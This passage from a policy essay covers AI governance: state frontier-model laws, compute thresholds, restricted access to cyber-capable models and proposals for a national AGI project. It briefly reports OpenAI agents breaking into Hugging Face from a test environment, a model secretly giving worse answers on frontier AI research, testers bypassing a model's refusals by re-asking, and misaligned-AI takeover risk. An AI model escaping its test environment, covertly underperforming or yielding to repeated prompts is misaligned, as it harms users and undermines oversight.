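The laws' effect on political power is harder to judge. Large developers must send officials in California and New York summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. Governments learn things they would otherwise not know, which gives them some power over the developers. The reporting also means that a small office deals regularly with a handful of companies, and in New York those companies pay its costs. This is normal for New York's financial regulator, which houses the office and already funds itself by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. California's law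 has been in force the longest, but eleven months is too short to tell whether governments or developers have gained power.

### What the companies wanted

Most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the American measures. Companies that expected a threshold to protect them should have welcomed it. Anthropic first asked for changes and then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI was also training very large models, supported the bill.

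SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than the later laws. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and $300 million for later ones. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. OpenAI responded to SB 53 by asking California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. The final law partly allows this, since the state may accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

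New York's governor signed a weaker RAISE Act than the legislature had passed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to Amodei, Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In Europe, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

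This record fits the view that most companies resisted rules in proportion to how much the rules would burden them. It doesn't show what Anthropic wanted. A company that already publishes a safety framework may want its rivals to do the same because it believes in frameworks, because complying would take it little extra work, or both.

### Companies near the line

A company with $490 million in revenue is exempt from duties that apply to one with $510 million. This gives companies little reason to stop growing, because one that turned away customers to avoid a cost of about 1% of revenue would lose far more than it saved. Companies that cross the threshold also get some time to prepare. California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and the version of the Illinois bill that went to the second chamber gave a newly large developer at least 90 days before its audit duty began.

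The revenue test has a bigger gap, because a lab funded by investors could train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. California would require a small lab with such a model to report serious incidents, but not to explain how it protects the model from theft or handles the risks of using it internally.

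Companies can't avoid the test by creating a small subsidiary, because the states add together the revenue of all companies under common control. A new AI lab that belongs to a large retailer would count as large from its first day. A lab in which Google or Amazon held only a minority stake, without control, would be judged on its own revenue alone, so the rule is lenient to start-ups that take money from technology giants, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

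A company near the compute threshold has more room to adjust. It can stop training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or put more of its computation into answering questions, which the law doesn't count. A start-up that does this avoids only the lighter duties. A large company might gain more, but stopping early makes sense only if the model is good enough to sell.

### Developers who modify someone else's model

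Small companies often get close to the frontier by further training an open-weight model on their own data. If a threshold included the computation used to train the original model, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars modifying it could have the same legal duties as a frontier lab.

California's law probably avoids this. It counts both the original training run and later modifications toward a model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This suggests that a start-up isn't responsible for computing power another company used. The case is harder if a company takes Llama 3.1 405B and adds 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own. The combined total is about 1.08 × 10²⁶, so the result looks like a frontier model, although neither company used that much alone. The text doesn't clearly say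 whether the second company is a frontier developer.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most start-ups could afford.

Under SB 1047, anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new one. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept much of the responsibility and had to take reasonable care that altered versions didn't cause disasters. This would have protected small companies that modify models, but it could have discouraged large ones from publishing models, since a developer can't control what strangers do with a download. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies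 under the developer's control. Even so, the bill might have concentrated capability by reducing the supply of strong open models, without regulating start-ups directly.

Lenient rules for modification also reduce safety. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little computation, so someone could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below a compute threshold.

### Fixed lines and cheaper computing

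A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The Biden administration adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The center also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

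Kumar and Manning made a more detailed forecast in April 2025. They assumed the world's computation for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would use 30–40% of it to train models they release. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute.

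| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These are counts of models, and one company may release several each year, so 81 models might come from 20 developers or fewer. The totals also include models released only in China, where neither EU nor US law applies. But the database behind the forecast covers only notable models, so it misses some smaller ones.

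The forecast also depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest training run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, compared with at most twenty if it uses 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale in the coming years. If the largest runs use a growing share of compute instead, fewer models will probably exceed the threshold than they predicted.

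Cheaper computing has the opposite effect. Kumar and Manning draw on an analysis in which AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $22 million in three years and $8 million in five. Companies that are not frontier developers could then afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

SB 1047 addressed this by covering a model only if the computing for it cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. After three years of such progress, $100 million would buy about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the effective threshold would have risen without a change in the law. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor as well, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with California's language. The revenue test now similarly limits which developers have the heavier duties.

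In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft federal bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 has about twice as many models above 10²⁵ as above 10²⁶, so he is right that the lower threshold reaches much further. How many start-ups the bill would burden depends on whether it also exempts companies with low revenue.

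A legislature could instead define the frontier relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and that this number will stay steady through 2028. But a developer might not know before training whether its model will count, because that depends on what its rivals do. A relative threshold also suits only some dangers. It makes sense if the worry is surprises from the newest models, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a larger model comes out. SB 53's drafters wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the bill's findings that such companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

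Someone also has to be able to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board to approve yearly updates, with one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. Under SB 53, a state department can only make recommendations to the legislature. This protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them, but they could cross the threshold if computing gets cheaper and the legislature doesn't raise it.

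### Whether to measure computation at all

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat computation as a rough indicator of danger, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and capable models tend to carry more serious risks. Developers can also predict how much computation they will use, and outsiders can check it, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists, and the result depends on how well the testers do their job.

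Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and closer examination, and that examination should determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger, older ones. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ operations marks a point where models become dangerous.

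Later developments have strengthened Hooker's objection. The Center for Data Innovation points out that developers can get much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost through distillation, in which a small model learns from the large one's answers. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final law doesn't. Reasoning models also do much of their computation when they answer a question, so a model can become more capable in use without a larger training run. The Center wants the federal testing body CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

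That would be better if the tests were good enough. But a company can't easily plan around a definition that changes every year, and leading labs that helped write it would gain influence over who counts as a frontier developer.

How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what the law requires above it. If developers only have to publish a report, wrongly including a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake could ruin a small company if the law bans release until the government approves. Thresholds are therefore much easier to defend in SB 53 than in a licensing law. Under either kind of law, they miss small models that are dangerous, and changing the number would not fix that for long.

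### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI companies rather than particular models. They argue that rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date and are difficult to update. Governments already regulate banks and insurers as businesses, partly because their risky products change faster than legislators can write rules for each one.

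Rules for the whole company suit some dangers better than rules for individual models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, the problem was a matter of how the company ran its tests and controlled its agents. Security against theft, treatment of whistleblowers and internal use of AI are also matters of company conduct, whichever model the company is training. A company-wide rule would continue to apply if the company replaced one large model with twenty small ones.

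The state laws are already partly company-based. They use compute and revenue together to define a large developer, but the safety framework then covers the company's security and internal governance. A purely company-based law would drop the compute threshold and might use spending on AI research instead. That would cover a rich lab with no sales, which the revenue test misses, and exempt a start-up even if computing became very cheap.

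It would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model efficiently, so it works best if the biggest spenders pose the most serious risks. If they don't, the law would need a second test based on what models can do, which would bring in the difficulties that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

A rule that covers only companies spending above a high threshold may be the safest choice for competition, because its direct costs fall only on companies that can easily pay them. It would do less to limit political power. Officials would still deal mainly with the same few companies, and customers might take supervision as a sign that those companies are safer than their rivals. Banking shows a similar danger, since the largest banks have some of the strictest rules and are also the ones that governments are least willing to let fail.

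## Restricting access to the strongest models

A developer with a dangerous model can limit the danger by choosing which customers get it. Engineers and criminals can both use a model that finds security flaws in software, but if the engineers get it a few months earlier, they can fix some of the flaws before the criminals find them. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

The strategy works only while few developers have the capability and all of them restrict access to it. Attackers need only a model that is good enough, so the head start ends when the least careful developer releases one. For illustration, if each developer able to build such a model has an independent 10% chance of releasing it without safeguards within a year, the chance that none does is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

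### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, saying it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

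Anthropic limited access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

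On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards.

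A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. Partners who use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity don't face that restriction.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal method for defeating Fable 5's safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test.

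Anthropic drew up the original list of users, but the US government soon gained the power to overrule it. In April Anthropic was discussing the model with officials, and by June it was expanding access in consultation with them. That month, export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of Fable 5's release, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* recounts. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved it, although the June expansion had included organisations in many other countries.

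### How soon OpenAI caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's cyber capability in the same month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Anthropic still led, but it was no longer the only developer with a model that could carry out such an attack on its own.

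In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety framework. It released the model on 3 September and an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the cost would deter few attackers.

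Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results do not reflect what the public can do with these models, because OpenAI's safeguards were off. But they do indicate what an attacker could do with an equally capable model that had no safeguards.

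OpenAI controls access mainly through the model's behaviour. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. It also has Daybreak, a programme for cyber defenders, and Google gives vetted defenders access to a model called Flash Cyber. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's assessment, warns business customers that what they can buy off the shelf is deliberately a step behind what the labs have.

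Anthropic at first withheld the whole model for nine weeks, even from companies that wanted help with something harmless, such as accounting software. Blocking only dangerous requests lets more people benefit sooner, but it relies on the safeguards working. Since June, Anthropic has done much the same as OpenAI, selling a public version that blocks dangerous requests and giving vetted users more access. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply.

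### The June dispute over AI research

Anthropic also made Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems used to train them or designing AI chips, though this work has little to do with hacking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original passage describing this restriction from the document that accompanied the model. Users whose requests triggered the hacking and biology safeguards would see that a weaker model had answered, while those working on frontier AI would get a worse answer from Fable 5 itself, without being told. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

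Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Howard, who had opposed licensing in 2023, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hampering anyone else who tried to do the same. Anthropic could partly answer Ball's concern about trust by being open, but openness doesn't address Howard's concern about power.

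According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic imposed the limit to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It hid the limit because users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to get right. An invisible one could be narrower and would interfere with fewer harmless requests. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

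The reversal left the restriction itself in place, as The Next Web (2026) observed. According to Anthropic's list of corrections for 11 June, flagged requests would now go to a weaker model, and users would be told.

The restriction probably matters most to smaller developers. OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models for this work, while a start-up or university may have nothing as good as Fable 5. The low share of traffic is not very reassuring, because a handful of organisations could include most of the potential challengers. If Anthropic's concern is that others lack safeguards, it could vet AI developers and give full access to careful ones. In November it was offering such vetting to security teams and life scientists but listed no equivalent programme for AI developers.

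### Who should control access

Konwinski cared less about the content of the June policy than about Anthropic thinking the decision was its to make. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a private company's approval to do important work. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes. He also argues that the internet flourished because its designers kept its basic protocols open when telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close them.

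The internet comparison is weaker for a model that can break into networks than for AI research in general. Publishing a network protocol doesn't give anyone the skills of an expert hacker. Konwinski's argument about error correction is stronger, because outside researchers can't find mistakes in a model they aren't allowed to study.

Asawa and Gonzalez propose a way to avoid choosing between unsafe openness and a few powerful labs. They want new institutions, funded by governments, philanthropists and industry, to give trusted researchers secure access to models' inner workings. At present, they point out, the labs choose which researchers get access, limit what they can study and can end their access at any time. They think publishing only weaker models would avoid the danger of openness but leave the labs in control of the frontier. Publishing the strongest models would be dangerous, and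 they doubt that a government that had already restricted Mythos-class models with safeguards would allow it.

AISI already does some of this work as a public body, but it could run the Zero Energy test only because OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards. The kind of institution Asawa and Gonzalez describe would need a right to such access, and enough money and staff to use it.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. If that body also chose who could use restricted models, no lab could favour its own partners. The body would become powerful, so it would need the same protections against favouritism as a licensing agency.

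### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan would put less effort into keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading (non-proliferation) and more into helping society withstand attacks, whoever has the tools (resilience). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their case doesn't depend on the models being weak.

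Anthropic's experience supports them on one important point. By June, the company reported, its partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check, disclose and fix them. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws, engineers fix 1,000 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after six months. Attackers would then have 4,000 flaws left to exploit. Doubling either the head start or the rate of repair would leave none. But faster repair would keep helping after the head start ended, and it wouldn't require excluding anyone.

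Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, since many partners also use the model to write fixes. Still, Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and about 200 organisations had access in June. The rest relied on their suppliers for fixes and on their own staff to install them.

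Glasswing combined both approaches, restricting the model to allow time for repairs. The disagreement is about where officials should direct additional money and attention, and for software, the repair bottleneck supports Kapoor and Narayanan's answer. Their case is weaker for biological weapons. Engineers can sometimes fix a program within days, but developing a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer, so even a short delay in access to a dangerous capability could be valuable.

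### What open release cannot undo

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a strategy that relies on restricting access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets out their advantages. Users can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and study them in ways that some safety research requires. Nobody can change or withdraw an open-weight model that a business has come to depend on, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access to that model for part of June.

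If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't monitor how people use it, ban an abusive user or add a better safeguard to copies already in circulation. People with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, testers got round the refusal just by asking again a few times.

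A developer can't take back a model once it has been openly released, which is a strong reason to delay release when tests find a serious new danger. This argument supports a delay until defences improve or comparable models are available anyway. It doesn't support leaving the decision with the developer indefinitely, since a company could always find another reason to wait.

Closed models aren't completely secure. Anthropic judged that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model. Withholding a model's weights also may not keep its abilities out of circulation for long, since AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

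### Who gained, and for how long

The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for at least eight weeks before the next 150 organisations joined, and for about six months before Anthropic opened its expanded programme to applications in October. Two of the first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they could use a tool that their smaller competitors lacked. But anyone who runs OpenBSD benefits from the fix for its 27-year-old flaw, so much of the gain went to people who never had access to the model.

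Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, which counts against the idea that it withheld the model simply to make money. During that time, it could still use the model itself. It also gained closer relationships with governments and some of the world's largest companies, and these may last longer than its technical lead. OpenAI came close to catching up in April, and the restriction did not change the number of frontier developers.

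The limit on AI development could do more than Glasswing to keep capability concentrated. Glasswing gradually admitted more organisations, and Anthropic said from the start that it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of this class safely and at scale. But it has given no date for lifting the limit on other AI developers' use of its best public model.

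## A single national project or a few national champions

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, but it had no say in what the company built next. A national AI project would give the government that control. Other proposals would keep the labs separate, with the state backing a few of them, or reserve advanced chips for an alliance of friendly countries. Supporters of all these proposals expect governments to treat advanced AI more like nuclear weapons or fighter aircraft than like ordinary software, but they disagree about how many developers should remain and who should command them.

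### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. He predicts that the leading labs will then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He doesn't think the government needs to own the labs, and imagines a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's.

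He calls this a forecast rather than a recommendation, but he also defends the project. He thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US government, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. After the most dangerous period, companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

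In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar-sounding proposal. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the trade publication MeriTalk reports. The original Manhattan Project put the work under a single command, but the commission wanted leading AI companies to receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That would create a few national champions, which could keep competing with one another.

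Amodei's 2026 essay proposes an alliance of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to their adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, but each would remain sovereign. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the benefits of membership would eventually attract the whole world. He thinks the stakes justify this because a country three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

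The most ambitious version of a single project would include both the United States and China. Readers raised this idea in response to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The US government can regulate a race among American companies, but no government can regulate one between the United States and China, so a joint project would solve a problem that is otherwise very hard to solve. Davidson and Hadshar think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to it. Members could also use what they learned in secret national projects. One reader preferred AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's idea, in which a coalition coordinates to build several AGIs on separate computing clusters so that nobody controls the only one.

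| Proposal | How many developers | Who directs them | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | One merged project | The US government, probably through contracts | Rival states, and private labs outside the merger |
| The commission's programme | Several favoured companies | The companies, with government as a major customer | Companies without contracts |
| Amodei's coalition | No set number | Companies, under their own governments' rules | States outside the coalition |
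| Joint international project | One, or several working together | The member governments | States that stay out |

### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still separate competitors, and the US government had become an important customer of all three. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI won contracts of up to the same size that summer. Through these contracts, the government gave the leading labs official standing but did not choose one over the others.

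Governments also invested in hardware. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models. That November, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research, the Genesis Mission. He compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's in the order, but left AI labs independent. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres in Europe for training AI. The gigafactories could make AI capability less concentrated if start-ups and universities get enough time on them, but if most of the time goes to one or two European champions, they would add a competitor or two at the frontier and do little for everyone else.

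Export controls have probably had the largest effect on which countries can compete. Amodei calls the US controls on chips and chip-making equipment a major contributor to the American lead. He supports the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills as a first step towards tighter controls, and wants allies to adopt similar ones. The controls protect all American labs, including Anthropic, from Chinese competition without favouring any one of them.

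US export controls on chips also affect people outside the rivalry between the United States and China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and start-ups around the world build on them. If the controls slow DeepSeek down, those start-ups become more dependent on American companies. However, clever engineering can partly make up for missing chips, as DeepSeek-V3 showed.

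The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast have not passed, so it could still come true. One of his triggers, an AI able to hack critical systems, more or less arrived with Claude Mythos Preview. Officials responded with voluntary testing, export controls and private negotiations with the companies. He was right that the national security agencies would get involved, but so far there has been no merger.

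### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar asked what would happen if the US government merged all Western AGI projects, or shut down all but the leader. They use "Western" to mean mostly American. They count a project as centralised only if a single organisation does all the pre-training, the long initial training run that gives a model most of its abilities. By this definition, five labs under strict government rules would still be five projects.

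Merging the labs would almost certainly reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation can slow down separate labs without a merger. Merging would also remove some useful incentives. Competing labs look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

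Merging American labs into a single project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips could lengthen it, which would give the US more time to stop and fix problems. But China might respond by merging its own labs. Suppose, for illustration, that separate American labs would reach a dangerous capability in 30 months and Chinese labs in 42, a lead of 12 months. If pooling chips speeds the Americans up by six months and bureaucracy slows them down by two, they get there in 26. If China's merged project gets there in 36, the American lead shrinks to 10 months and everyone has less time to prepare.

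Forethought lists other ways the plan could backfire. China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

A single project might be easier to protect from theft, because attackers would have fewer systems to break into and the government would provide its best security. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier labs as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese state, and adds that a national project wouldn't be easy to secure either. A merged project would also be a more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar note that it could even employ more people than the labs it replaced, for example 1,000 instead of 100 at each of three labs, and each of them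 could leak or spy.

The clearest effect of a single project would be to concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate lab, and no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all. It would also be closer to the government, partly because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Congress could limit the project's lobbying, require it to be open about its capabilities, and let many companies sell services based on its models. But these would be political choices that a government could reverse, whereas a lab with competitors has to keep selling good products to stay in business.

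Davidson and Hadshar tentatively concluded that centralising would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They stressed their uncertainty, and wrote that good and bad versions of either arrangement would differ far more than one project differs from several. Their view also depends on thinking that an AI takeover is fairly unlikely. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and said someone with a higher estimate might reasonably weigh the risks differently.

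Aschenbrenner would say there isn't really a choice, because a government project is coming anyway. Forethought disputes this. Rising costs reduce the number of labs, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. And a government can get a great deal of control through contracts and regulation without merging the labs.

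A leading lab could also pull so far ahead that it became the only one that mattered, especially once AI did most AI research. To limit this lead, the analysis suggests making the lab sell access to models nearly as good as its best at a low price, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Selling weights would create more copies that could be stolen, which works against the security argument.

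### The main replies

The most worked-out reply compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are AIs that do what their makers intend, others are AIs that don't, and nobody can be sure beforehand which they will draw. If one bad AI can do irreparable damage, the number of draws matters even when nobody is racing. If each project has a 5% risk of producing a bad AI, the chance of at least one is 14% with three projects and 26% with six. The commenter thinks a good AI built three months earlier might not help much, because it is easier to destroy or extort people than to protect them.

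Davidson answered that one good project could also save the rest. It might find an alignment method that others can copy, or prove to officials that the usual training methods produce dangerous AI. If each project has a 40% chance of finding a solution, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five will. Both calculations treat the projects as independent. The labs hire from the same pool and use similar methods, so they would often succeed or fail together, which weakens both arguments.

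The remaining disagreement is about how much one good project could help everyone else. The commenter doubted that companies would share valuable discoveries with competitors, and hadn't seen them compete to be safest. Davidson thought that, at the capability levels of the next few years, one good project would help more than one bad project would hurt, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, he said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

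A related reply is that a model may be easier to steal when several labs have one. If attackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, and splitting their efforts among three labs cuts that to 33% at each, they still have a 70% chance of getting at least one. The chance per lab would have to fall to about 21% for three labs to be as safe as one. One of the two authors replied that the government could probably bring between two and five projects up to a very high standard of security, so there might be no weakest lab to attack. Protecting five labs well would be expensive, but not obviously unaffordable compared with the sums going into AI.

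Another reader said that the comparison should hold capability fixed, because a model of a given ability is equally tempting to steal whoever owns it, and a single project would guard it better. Davidson and Hadshar partly accepted this, but thought that China would learn from the merger how much the United States valued AGI and would try harder to steal it. The Chinese government's limited reaction to nine years of American talk about a race suggests this effect could be weak, though a trillion-dollar project would be much harder to dismiss as talk.

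Several readers thought a single project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree to a pause and researchers who noticed something worrying could investigate it without losing customers to a rival. Others expected a government project to be slow anyway, and saw this as an advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. Readers also disagreed about precedents. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the bomb, but there had been almost no Western effort before it. One commenter blamed decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion on a faction that won most of the public money for a single reactor design, while another thought fusion was centralised because it was hard. Davidson and Hadshar didn't want a slowdown caused by bureaucracy, because bureaucracy would also make the project worse at safety.

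All of these benefits depend on who is in charge. One commenter abandoned a draft post about the advantages of a national project after deciding that the administration of the day would appoint someone who didn't take the dangers seriously. Regulation depends on the same administration, but a bad regulator of five labs can make fewer mistakes at once than a bad director of the only lab.

### One trainer and many sellers

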